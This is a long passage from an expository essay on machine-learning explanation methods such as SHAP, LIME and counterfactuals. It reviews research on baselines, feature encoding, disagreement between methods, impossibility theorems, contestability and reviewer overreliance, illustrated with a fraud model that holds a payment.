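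Suppose each payment record also includes the device's time zone, which the model ignores but which is foreign exactly when the network is. One payment in ten has a foreign network, independently of the device and the amount. Under a marginal baseline, a foreign network gets 3.6 points (its 4 points minus the average of 0.4), and the time zone gets none. Under a conditional baseline, a foreign time zone reveals that the network is foreign, so whichever of the two is added first gets all 3.6 points. Averaging over both orders gives each of them 1.8 points, so the chart shows a bar for the time zone even though the model never used it.

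Conditional SHAP can give importance to a feature the model does not use, including on real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) used a health survey of 25,535 people to fit a linear model to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Marginal SHAP gave body mass index a score of zero. Conditional SHAP gave it some importance and lowered the scores of the other features, because body mass index is correlated with them.

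This is consistent with the dummy axiom as Shapley stated it. The axiom says that a feature scores zero if it adds nothing to the value function, and the time zone does add something to the conditional value function. Critics of conditional SHAP want a stricter rule, under which a feature scores zero if changing it never changes the model's output.

Marginal SHAP follows the stricter rule, but it mixes features from different cases, so it can combine an account opened yesterday with a record of 400 earlier payments. No such customer exists, and the model saw nothing like it during training, so its output there could be almost anything, yet that output still goes into the average. Sarpong and Commey describe how this has divided researchers. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the marginal version for almost every use, arguing that the conditional one confuses association with causation.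 Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management, because impossible inputs can lead to implausibly large scores for highly correlated features.

Chen and colleagues, who include both of SHAP's inventors, argue that neither version is right in general. They call marginal scores "true to the model" and conditional scores "true to the data", and say the choice depends on what somebody wants to know. In the first of two supporting experiments, they fitted a logistic regression to loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and let hypothetical applicants reset up to ten features to the average, starting with those SHAP ranked highest. Following the marginal scores lowered the predicted risk of default much more than following the conditional scores.

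The other experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The fitted model was only a means of finding those 40 genes. Here the conditional SHAP scores recovered more of the true genes. The model tended to pick one gene from each correlated group, and conditional SHAP spread the credit back over the group.

The loan experiment is weaker evidence than it seems, because a feature's marginal score in a linear model is the change from resetting that feature to its average, so the marginal ranking was certain to do better. The general point still seems right, and it favors marginal or fixed baselines for a reviewer who wants to know what drove the model's output. Chen and colleagues reach the same conclusion for most uses of explanation. They see one use for conditional scores in auditing, where a score for an excluded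 feature such as race could show that the model depends on it through other features. They add that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find those features.

Conditional scores also present practical difficulties. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) notes that they require hard-to-get estimates of how every set of absent features depends on the present ones. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained fast models to predict SHAP scores under eight different value functions. With a fixed baseline of zeros, the fast model picked the same top feature as KernelSHAP about 90% of the time, compared with only 63% for the conditional version.

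Users may not know which version they have. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function in 2017, but in practice they approximated it with the marginal one, as Chen and colleagues point out. A compromise between the two uses marginal scores but allows only realistic combinations of features. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues left it out of their tests because it was too slow for live payment systems.

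### Recoding a feature

Even with the baseline settled, scores depend on how a developer encodes a feature. Age can enter a model as a number of years or as a band such as 30 to 39, and race can have eight, four or two categories. Hwang and colleagues tested choices like these on two sets of American census data from Virginia. They used XGBoost tree ensembles to predict whether a person's income was above $50,000 in the first set, which had 46,144 people, and whether a person had public health insurance in the second, which had 25,524.

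In their main tests, the researchers grouped age into bands, trained a new model on the grouped data and compared its SHAP scores with those of a model that used exact ages. The income data had only eight features, but each category had its own column, so the rankings were long, and age moved by as many as 20 places in some people's rankings. Where age had ranked first, it often fell by three to five places. Age generally became more important as the number of bands increased. Merging White people with either Black or Asian people in one category could bring the importance of race close to zero.

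Every regrouping used a new model, so these results do not quite show that SHAP misstated anything. A model given only five age bands has less information about age and may rely on it less, in which case the lower score is accurate.

In a more worrying comparison, Hwang and colleagues kept the model the same and changed only how age was entered. For one person in the income data, they replaced the exact age with the median of its band, using twelve equal bands only about six years wide. Age dropped from first to fifth in importance, though both explanations still pointed to the outcome the model had predicted. A reviewer checking whether age drove the decision would probably have reacted differently to the two charts. People who want to hide a model's reliance on a protected feature can also exploit such weaknesses.

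A firm can reduce the risk of causing this problem by accident if it explains the same inputs the model receives and records how it grouped them. This does not show which grouping is best, but it keeps the explanation tied to the model in use.

### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several attribution methods on the same output, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most counted it as disagreement if two methods chose different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. One recalled a loan refusal where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. All but one of the 25 thought the sizes of the scores were not comparable between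 methods.

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures of agreement and applied them to LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes with each input. Their data covered criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on seven features of defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. The methods disagreed more on the loan data, which had 20 features. For news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position.

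LIME and KernelSHAP agreed much more closely on photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and about 95% of their top features in common. Both scored the same large patches of each image, so how finely the input is divided may matter as much as the choice of method.

In the study, about 25 practitioners also saw pairs of explanations for the same defendant and were asked which they would rely on. In 86% of their answers, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favorite method, or did not know how to choose. They picked KernelSHAP in about two thirds of the disagreements that involved it. This is a little worrying because a popular method may not suit the question.

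The 2022 figures left open how much of the disagreement came from approximation error and how much from the methods computing different things. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues addressed this for SHAP in 2026 by using the same algorithm for all eight value functions, on five datasets and two kinds of model. The variants still disagreed, and in a structured way. The marginal version agreed with one that draws each absent feature separately. The fixed baseline of zeros matched neither, and the conditional version gave scores that reflected correlations in the data more than the behavior of the model. So at least part of the disagreement would remain even with unlimited computing power. (Whether reviewers notice such differences is a separate matter.)

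Agreement between the methods is not very reassuring either. In the table above, SHAP with the ordinary baseline and the narrow version of LIME put the three features in the same order with the same signs, and they agree perfectly on all six of Krishna and colleagues' measures. Yet a reviewer would infer from one chart that the payment would have scored 50 from a familiar device, and from the other that it would have scored 26. The measures leave out the sizes of the scores, as the data scientists wanted, but a reviewer needs the sizes to tell whether a payment would have crossed the threshold.

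### A zero for the only feature that matters

A group of critics has gone further and argued that SHAP's scores can be wrong by any sensible standard. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, make the case with small constructed models. One of them has two yes-or-no features:

| First feature | Second feature | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
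| 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the case to explain, both features are 1 and the output is 1. The output is 1 whenever the first feature is 1, so changing only the second feature does not affect it. Marques-Silva and colleagues define a feature as relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the output, so they call the first feature relevant and the second irrelevant.

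The SHAP scores for this example treat all four inputs as equally likely. With neither feature known, the average output is 0.75. It is 1 if only the first feature is known, 1.25 if only the second is known, and 1 if both are. The first feature, the only relevant one, therefore adds 0.25 when it is revealed first and −0.25 when it is revealed second, so its average score is zero. The second feature, which is irrelevant, adds 0.5 when it is revealed first and nothing when it is revealed second, so its score is 0.25, the whole difference between the model's output and the average.

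The arithmetic is correct. Learning that the second feature is 1 raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25 if the first feature is still unknown. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), an earlier paper in the same line of criticism, traces the fault to counting that case. Any coalition of players can form in Shapley's games, but the paper argues that some sets of features should not count in explaining an output. A fixed baseline does not solve the problem. If the baseline sets both features to zero, the relevant feature scores 0.5 and the irrelevant one scores 1.

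The model's four outputs were chosen so that two contributions cancel exactly, which would rarely happen in a real model. But Marques-Silva and colleagues give a whole family of such models, in which the relevant feature always scores zero while the irrelevant one can have any score except zero. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) extend this family to models with continuous inputs and outputs in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) concludes that SHAP will mislead people about arbitrarily many classifiers. That conclusion is about how many such models exist, so it gives someone who reviews fraud alerts little idea of how often a firm would deploy one.

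The critics would keep Shapley values but replace the value function, which they blame for the errors. Their replacement gives a coalition of features a value of 1 if those features guarantee the output and 0 if they don't. In the two-feature model, the first feature then correctly scores 1 and the second scores 0. Létoffé and colleagues describe a program, nuSHAP, that estimates these scores. For complex models, it checks only a sample of cases to decide whether features guarantee the output.

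The repair also works on the held payment if the output being explained is the decision to hold it. An unfamiliar device and a large amount together guarantee a score of at least 76, and no smaller set of features guarantees a hold. The device and the amount therefore get ½ each, and the network gets 0. The reviewer can then see that the network did not matter to the hold, which is unclear from the 4 points SHAP gives it. But the new scores no longer show how many points each feature contributed.

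When the output is a number, these scores also depend on how much it may change and still count as the same, which someone must decide. If the coalition has to guarantee an output of exactly 80, all three features are necessary and each gets ⅓. If a difference of 5 points is acceptable, the scores go back to ½, ½ and 0.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match) and gives the top few features the most weight. They describe the two rankings as essentially uncorrelated. That seems a little strong, since the average overlap was 0.84 on one small dataset and 0.70 on another, but it was below 0.5 on eight of the eleven and about zero on images of handwritten digits. So the two methods usually rank features differently. The comparison can't show which ranking is better, because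 nuSHAP's value function builds in the standard of relevance that the critics use to judge SHAP.

Létoffé and colleagues quote a defence of SHAP that concedes it has limitations but points to its effectiveness in practice, its part in discoveries published in leading journals and its more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. They reply that popularity does not establish rigor. That is fair, because a citation count cannot show whether a feature with a score of zero was really irrelevant to the output.

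Chen and colleagues gave a better defence in 2020, when they answered earlier critics by arguing that a value function is good or bad only for a particular purpose. Applied to the present criticism, this would mean that SHAP explains why the output differs from the average, while the critics want to know what guaranteed the output. The defence seems right as far as it goes, but it also means that a firm should not present SHAP scores to reviewers as a general measure of importance.

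### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that pairs like the two fraud models with identical charts exist very widely. The paper was partly a response to a real use of SHAP in medicine. Researchers studying who may join cancer drug trials had taken Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured benefit of the treatment.

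The theorem assumes that the method is complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up (the efficiency axiom). Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Both assumptions hold for SHAP and for Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the model's gradients along the path from the baseline to the case. LIME is not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

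There are two further assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the user is asking about. (Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof also extends to discrete features with more than a few values.)
- The family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behavior near the case with a simple shape made of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this, while linear models do not.

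Suppose a user wants to know whether a model behaves in one way or another near the case, for example whether its output rises or falls as a feature increases. The user looks at the scores and applies any rule at all to decide. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behavior in a model that has it, and specificity is the chance of correctly ruling it out in a model that lacks it, both taken for the worst model in the family. The theorem states that

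$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin instead of using the scores would give 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit. No rule based on the scores can guarantee a better result.

One feature is enough to show the idea behind the proof. Suppose a model outputs 10 for a baseline payment of $50 and 40 for the payment under review, which is $500. By completeness, the amount's score must be 30, the difference between the two outputs. In one such model, the output rises steadily from $50 to $500 and keeps rising. In another, it climbs to 45 at $450 and is falling when it reaches 40 at $500. A slightly larger payment would raise the first model's output and lower the second's, but the amount's score is 30 in both. This is because completeness sets the score from the outputs at the two endpoints, whatever the slope at $500. Linearity extends the argument to any number of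 features, since a model that uses only the amount can be written as a sum of one function per feature, with every function except the amount's equal to zero.

The theorem doesn't cover yes-or-no features like those of the held payment, although the two fraud models with the same chart show that a similar problem exists for such features. Tree ensembles don't strictly satisfy the theorem's richness assumption either, because their outputs change in steps rather than along slopes. But the $500 example would work just as well with steps, so using tree ensembles does little to protect a fraud team from the problem.

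The more serious limitation is that the guarantee concerns the worst case, and the scores might be more reliable for models trained on real data than for the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues examined this in two ways. First, they considered a simple family of curves with one random coefficient and proved that the sign of the score gives the wrong direction for between a quarter and a half of them.

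They then trained small neural networks on five tables of data, including one of credit approvals, and on three sets of images. They tested whether each method's scores showed if increasing a feature by up to a tenth of its range would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every test, and no method beat guessing on the images. On the tables, LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better, probably because they use only the model's behavior near the case being explained.

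The experiments used small networks and tested the effects of small changes, which SHAP was not designed to measure. They are poor evidence that SHAP computes the wrong thing, but good evidence against a common way of using it. A positive score does not mean that increasing the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero does not mean that the output is independent of the feature.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the theorem is unsurprising, because a list of separate scores can easily fail to capture a highly non-linear model. It offers its own proof that such lists fail even for simple functions with just one group of correlated features. Bilodeau and colleagues would dispute part of this, since they describe their counterexamples as very simple. The more useful contribution of *Sum-of-Parts* is its proposed remedy of scoring groups of features together. If the held payment's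 device and amount form one group, SHAP gives the group 66 points and the network 4. Subtracting 66 from 80 leaves 14, which is the model's output when both are normal. The group score doesn't show the effect of changing only the device, but it also doesn't lead a reviewer to guess wrongly about that effect.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the exact question and then running the model on the inputs that would answer it. A firm can find out whether a familiar device would have released the payment without an attribution method, by changing the device and running the model once, which gives an output of 26.

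Questions about a range of values take more runs. Suppose someone wants to know whether a feature can move the output by at least ε anywhere within a distance δ above its current value, and suppose that the output never changes faster than L times the change in the feature. Test n random values and report an effect if any of them moves the output by more than ε. This never reports an effect that isn't there, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that it finds a real one with a probability of at least

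$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each run has a 40% chance of finding the effect, so five runs find it about 92% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten features at the same settings, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a success rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. That may be acceptable for an audit but would be slow for every alert, though most of a reviewer's questions are narrower.

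Direct queries can also involve impossible inputs. A real fraud model might use whether the device is familiar, the number of days since the customer first used it, and the number of earlier payments from it. Changing only the first feature would describe a familiar device with no history of use. To query the model about the customer's old phone, the firm has to change all three together, and someone who understands the data has to identify those features.

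## Can an explanation show that the output is wrong?

Changing the device and rerunning the fraud model reliably shows how the device affects the model's output, but the customer whose money is on hold says the payment is honest. Even a faithful explanation doesn't settle whether she is right. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests faithfulness by whether an explanation helps an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs, so an explanation could pass no matter who made the payment.

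Suppose thieves made 80 of 100 large payments from unfamiliar devices over foreign networks. The model gives each payment a score of 80, which is as accurate as its three features allow, and the firm holds them all. SHAP also gives every payment the same feature scores of 36, 30 and 4, because it works from the model, the baseline and the features, which are the same for all 100. So a reviewer cannot use the chart to tell the 20 honest payments from the rest. Similarly, *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) distinguishes helping someone predict a language model from helping them judge whether its answer is right, and finds that improving their judgment takes outside information.

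### Checking the model against what people know

The usual argument for explanations is that the reader supplies the outside information. Selbst and Barocas discuss two famous examples in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018). In one, Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model for pneumonia patients associated asthma with a lower risk of death, which anyone who knows a little about asthma would question. The pattern was real, but it arose because asthma patients watched their breathing, came to hospital earlier and got faster treatment. In the other, LIME showed that an image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies mainly by the snow in the background.

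Both times, people recognized the feature, knew something about it and could tell how the mistake had come about. Selbst and Barocas think people can judge patterns this way when they are obviously sound or obviously absurd, but not when they are merely strange. If the hospital's model had relied on skin cancer instead of asthma, a doctor could not have explained the pattern but would have had no good reason to dismiss it. Much of the value of machine learning lies in patterns that nobody would have guessed, so a reviewer who rejects every surprise loses some of that value. People also find plausible stories too easily. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had been in the snow, and they suspect that the story would have been just as convincing with the animals swapped.

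These examples also reveal faults in a model as a whole, but a reviewer deciding about one payment needs to know how strongly such a fault suggests that this output is wrong.

### What a coefficient with the wrong sign proves

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, give a formal answer. A decision is contestable, in their sense, if it is wrong in a way that someone could use to challenge it. They distinguish four levels, with the strongest grounds first:

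| Level | What is wrong | For the held payment |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges the actual fact | The payment is honest |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision misjudges what the true features warrant | Among payments with the same true features, no more than 40% are fraudulent |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes an epistemic error about some similar case | The model wrongly holds or releases some payment much like this one |
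| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is off for some similar case | The score is off for some payment much like this one, perhaps without affecting any decision |

The 20 honest payments above are normatively contestable but not epistemically contestable, because 80% of payments with the same features are fraudulent. The lower two levels are compatible with a correct decision about the payment under review, and Freiesleben and colleagues argue that LIME and similar methods do not get beyond those levels.

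Their theorem about LIME starts from a reviewer who correctly believes that a larger amount never makes fraud less likely. LIME nevertheless gives the amount a negative coefficient. Suppose that LIME draws all its altered copies from within a small distance of the case and varies the features independently. The theorem says that the model must be inaccurate somewhere within that distance if

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(g(z) - f(z))^2\bigr] < \operatorname{Var}(w_k z_k)$$

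Here f is the model, g is LIME's surrogate, z is a random copy of the case, and w_k is the coefficient of feature k, which is the amount. The left side is the surrogate's average squared error, and the right side measures how much the amount's term varies across the copies.

To see why, suppose that the model is exactly right everywhere nearby. Its output then never falls as the amount rises, because the true risk never does, but the surrogate's output does fall. Averaging over the other features leaves a falling line as the approximation to a curve that never falls. The closest such curve to the line is flat, at the line's average height, and even then the average squared error equals the variance on the right. If the surrogate's error is smaller than that, the model must be wrong somewhere nearby.

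The condition is hard to meet for short bars. Suppose the fraud model subtracted 4 points for a foreign network instead of adding them. With all eight inputs weighted equally, LIME would give the network a coefficient of −4, and the surrogate would be off by 12 points on every input. Its average squared error would be 144, but the network's term would have a variance of 4, so the theorem would not apply. A coefficient of −30 with the same error would meet the condition, because the term's variance would be 225.

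Even when the condition holds, the decision may be right. In Freiesleben and colleagues' counterexample, a single feature x runs from 0 to 1, and the true probability equals x. The model's estimate is 2x up to 0.5 and 2 − 2x after that, and the threshold for acting is 0.5. For a case at x = 0.6, LIME fits the model perfectly using copies of the case with x within 0.1 of that value, and its coefficient is −2, which has the wrong sign. The model is inaccurate, since it estimates 0.8 when the true probability is 0.6. But both the estimate and the true probability are above 0.5 throughout that range, so the model makes the right decision about every case in it.

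They prove similar results for two other methods. One is the counterfactual explanation, combined with the belief that very similar cases deserve the same decision. Their decision tree, trained on German credit data, refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344, but it would have accepted a request for 1,382. If the two requests deserve the same answer, the tree is wrong about one of them, but the wrong decision could be the acceptance rather than the refusal.

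The other method is Anchors, later developed by the researchers who created LIME. It finds conditions under which the model almost always makes the same decision in similar cases. If these overlap enough with conditions that a reviewer knows justify the opposite decision, the model must be getting some similar case wrong. A stronger conclusion seems possible when the case under review meets the reviewer's conditions. For example, if a held payment meets conditions that justify releasing it, the hold itself is wrong, but the reviewer could have worked that out without the anchor.

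None of these theorems covers SHAP. Freiesleben and colleagues mention Shapley values only briefly, noting in a footnote that a counterfactual version depends too heavily on inputs far from the case to detect even nearby inaccuracies reliably. A weaker result can easily be derived. A SHAP score averages what a feature adds to different coalitions of other features, so a negative score means that the feature lowers the output for at least one coalition. With a fixed baseline, each coalition corresponds to an actual input, which takes some values from the case and the rest from the baseline. If the feature never truly lowers the risk, the model must be wrong about at least one of these inputs. But that input could be nearly an ordinary payment, so the error would be little evidence that the model is wrong about the held payment.

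### Three grounds for reversing a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues then look beyond explanations and identify three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal.

The first is disagreement among equally good models. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as a random seed, so the firm could have ended up with many other models of about the same accuracy. Researchers call such a group of models a Rashomon set. Suppose 70 of 100 such models would hold the payment and 30 would release it. At least 30 of the models are wrong, whichever decision the features warrant. If the firm in effect picked its model at random, it had at least a 30% chance of picking one that is wrong about this payment.

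This lower bound is the share of models in the minority, so it can't exceed 50%. It therefore never shows that a hold is more likely wrong than right, and here the 70 models may well be correct. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) says that such disagreement concerns whether a prediction could have been different, not whether it is correct. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) calls the minority share the conflict ratio and recommends involving people when it is high. That seems a better use for it than reversing decisions automatically.

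To estimate the ratio, a firm can train a few hundred models with different settings on resampled data and keep the accurate ones. Frohnapfel and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which the features carried no information about the answer for half of the cases. Training 10,000 models on the same sample missed much of the disagreement, while training 200 on resampled data gave ratios close to the true ones. A ratio of zero can still be misleading, since the models may be too alike to reveal disagreement.

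The available evidence suggests that most cases produce little conflict between models, at least in some settings. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) compared 78 similarly accurate models on people released from Catalan prisons in 2019. All 78 agreed about nearly 70% of the people, and two models picked at random agreed about 91% of the time. But their errors largely overlapped, so this agreement does not mean that the models were usually right. Comparable models had a balanced accuracy of about 70%, where guessing gives 50%. Frohnapfel and colleagues found more conflict on a version of the COMPAS data. They examined over two million decision trees and found some disagreement about roughly half of the people.

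The Catalan models disagreed mainly about people near the threshold, where mistakes matter least to whoever set it. If the true chance of fraud is 40%, the firm with a threshold of 40 expects to lose the same amount whether it holds or releases the payment. Singh and Castillo would settle disagreements in the prisoner's favor by using the lowest risk score from any of the models. This wrongly flagged 27.8% of people who did not reoffend, compared with 43.0% for the single models they started from, but it missed 31.1% of those who did, up from 17.0%. They defend the policy with the legal principle of giving defendants the benefit of the doubt. A payments firm would need a different argument for releasing a payment whenever at least one good model scores it below the threshold.

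Wrong input values are a more direct ground for saying that the output is wrong. Suppose a software update changed how the customer's old phone identifies itself, so the firm recorded a familiar device as unfamiliar. With the record corrected, the model's score falls to 26 and the payment should go through. If the wrong input had instead been the network, the corrected score would be 76 and the hold would stand. The theorem behind this assumes that the model's decision is correct when its input values are true, which seems to conflict with the first ground. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that a firm could reject the assumption only by questioning the model it relies on. That is a good reply in a dispute with the firm, but a reviewer who wants to know whether the payment is honest still has to consider that the score of 26 could also be wrong.

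The remaining ground is a relevant fact missing from the model's input. If the customer has just replaced a lost phone, the record is accurate and the device is unfamiliar, but the input doesn't include the innocent reason. Only this one of the three grounds could separate the 20 honest payments from the 80 fraudulent ones, because they all have the same features. There is usually no model that includes the new fact, so the reviewer has to judge how much it should change the risk, knowing that someone who stole the card can also claim to have a new phone.

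Freiesleben and colleagues support this ground with a theorem that extra evidence, used optimally, never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. The intuition is that a decision-maker could always ignore the evidence. But the theorem counts all mistakes equally, which is appropriate only when the decision threshold is 50%. Suppose 200 payments each have a 39% chance of being fraudulent. A firm with a threshold of 40% releases them all and misses 78 frauds. New evidence then splits the payments into 100 with a 45% chance of fraud and 100 with a 33% chance. The firm now holds the first group, which includes 55 honest payments, and releases the second, which includes 33 frauds, so its mistakes rise to 88. The theorem can be repaired by counting the cost of mistakes instead of their number. If a missed fraud costs $3 and a wrongful hold costs $2, the ratio that justifies a 40% threshold,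 the new evidence reduces the total cost from $234 to $209.

### Using the scores to decide what to check

Attribution scores can help a reviewer look for the second and third kinds of evidence. A fraud model with hundreds of features depends on far more records than anyone can verify, so the features with the longest bars make a reasonable shortlist of what to check. For the held payment, the chart rightly suggests that the network is a poor place to start.

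Which record to check first depends on how likely the record is to be wrong and whether a correction would change the decision, as well as on the length of its bar. The amount has the longest bar here, but a payment system rarely gets an amount wrong, while device recognition is error-prone, so the reviewer should probably check the device first. Running the model with a familiar device shows whether an error in that record could change the decision.

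Researchers disagree about whether an explanation must let people verify the output in order to help them. According to *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Fok and Weld argued in 2024 that explanations rarely make people and AI better together than either is alone, because they do not support such checks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) replies that an explanation can also be useful through its correlation with the truth. For example, a firm's records might show that most alerts in which the device has the longest bar turn out to be false. The chart would then be evidence that this alert is false, although nothing in it verifies the payment. The reply seems correct, but it makes the value of the chart depend on a track record that someone has to collect. (Whether reviewers do better with such charts in practice is a question for experiments.)

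### Is a reason to investigate enough?

The theorems apply a high standard, under which an explanation must justify reversing a decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish evidence strong enough to overturn a decision from evidence strong enough to trigger a review. They adopt the lower standard, under which a person needs to show only a serious possibility of error.

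The gap between the two standards can be large for a reviewer. If phoning the customer costs the firm $4 and a wrongful hold costs $80, the call is worthwhile whenever it has more than a 5% chance of freeing an honest payment. A LIME coefficient with the wrong sign might well be enough to justify the call. It is still a weak signal because, as Freiesleben and colleagues point out, most models are wrong somewhere. To set a rule, a firm would need to know how much more often decisions are wrong when an explanation looks absurd, which neither paper measures.

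Even by the lower standard, Huang and Grote are fairly pessimistic about counterfactual explanations. In one of their examples, a bank refuses a woman a mortgage because its records, which are wrong, show too much debt relative to her income. A counterfactual explanation would reveal the error only if it happened to mention that ratio, and the bank could more easily have asked her to check her file. In another example, a model predicts that a vegan is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual explanation is that it would not have done so if he ate meat. The likely reason is that vegan diets contain less iron. But he has thalassemia, which tends to cause excess iron, so the pattern probably does not apply to him. The explanation helps him only because he knows enough medicine to recognize this.

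Counterfactual explanations do best in cases of discrimination. If a rejected job applicant would have got an interview had he been white, he may be able to challenge the decision on that fact alone, without showing that he would have been good at the job. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set such ethical grounds aside, so this is more an exception to their pessimism than a refutation of it. Reading only the longest bars can also miss discrimination, because a feature with a small score can still decide a case near the threshold. Huang and Grote argue that the applicant should be able to object even if race was not the main reason.

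Choosing the right counterfactual is difficult because many are true at once, and a firm can pick those that suit it. A model might reject an applicant who would have succeeded as a white man, even though changing only race or only sex would have made no difference. The number of combinations to test grows exponentially with the number of such features. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people run several queries of their own on the model, with help from a case worker who knows the model and the field. They would limit the number of queries, because repeated queries can let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information. In fraud detection, a thief could also use the answers to learn which payments get through. A reviewer inside the firm can avoid most of that risk by asking the customer what looks wrong and running the queries without passing on the scores.

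## Do reviewers decide better when they see the scores?

On the evidence so far, reviewers usually don't decide better when they see the scores. People often decide better with a model's output than without it, but adding attribution scores or similar explanations has rarely made their decisions more accurate. It has often made people more confident, or more willing to follow the model. There are exceptions, and some of them fit a fairly simple account of what an explanation can add.

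### What a fair test needs

Amarasinghe and colleagues set out four requirements for a study. Participants should do a real task, and the study should measure success the way the organization does. The data should come from the place where the model is used. The participants should be people who do the job. The comparison should isolate what the explanation adds and include enough cases to detect a difference.

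Some encouraging results don't meet the last requirement. In an early study of SHAP, five anesthesiologists judged which surgical patients were at risk of low blood oxygen, and they did better with a model and its explanations than on their own. But no condition showed them the model's output without the explanations, so we can't tell whether the explanations helped. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists the study's AUCs as 0.66 for the doctors alone, 0.78 for the doctors with the system, and 0.81 for the model alone. The doctors could have improved this much just by relying on the model.

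Asking people whether an explanation was useful, or testing whether it helps them predict the model's output, is also not enough to show that it improves their decisions. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite experiments in which neither measure predicted how well people did on the real task.

Even accuracy on the real task can mislead if it is the only measure. A reviewer can accept a right output, override a wrong one, accept a wrong one or override a right one, and *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) counts each of these separately. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 payments. Without a chart, a reviewer accepts 85% of its right outputs and half of its wrong ones, so she decides 68 + 10 = 78 cases correctly. With a chart, she accepts 95% of the right outputs and 80% of the wrong ones, so she decides 76 + 4 = 80 correctly. Her accuracy is higher with the chart, but she accepts 16 of the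 model's 20 mistakes instead of 10. If the model were right about only 60 payments and her acceptance rates stayed the same, she would decide 71 cases correctly without the chart and 65 with it.

Accepting wrong outputs is called overreliance, and rejecting right ones is called underreliance. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that overreliance is a behavior, not a feeling of trust. One common cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can be strong even without an explanation. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people answered questions about meals for diabetics before and after seeing an AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, people who had started with the right answer switched to a wrong one in 94 of 203 cases.

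### Eight versions of SHAP and 3,735 reviews

An experiment from April 2026 meets many of these requirements. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, five of whom were professional fraud analysts. About half of the participants rated their knowledge of machine learning as high, and two thirds already knew Shapley-based explanations. Only one of the five datasets covered card fraud; the others covered two kinds of credit, income and risk in pregnancy.

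Each participant saw some cases with no explanation and others with different versions of SHAP, in random order and without knowing which version was which. The screen was otherwise the same. For each case, participants chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. The analysis adjusted for the dataset, the model, case difficulty and the participant's experience.

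The results are odds ratios. The odds of a correct decision are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 75% accuracy means odds of 3. An odds ratio divides the odds with an explanation by the odds without one, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. If people were right 75% of the time without an explanation, a ratio of 1.19 would raise that to about 78%, and a ratio of 0.76 would lower it to about 70%. For confidence, the ratio compares the odds of a higher rather than a lower rating. The 95% intervals below are calculated from the study's standard errors.

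| How SHAP filled in absent features | Accuracy: odds ratio (95% interval) | Confidence: odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 (0.71–1.52) | 1.20 (0.94–1.53) |
| Averages | 1.05 (0.71–1.55) | 1.49 (1.16–1.91) |
| Random values from a fixed range | 0.84 (0.58–1.22) | 1.02 (0.79–1.31) |
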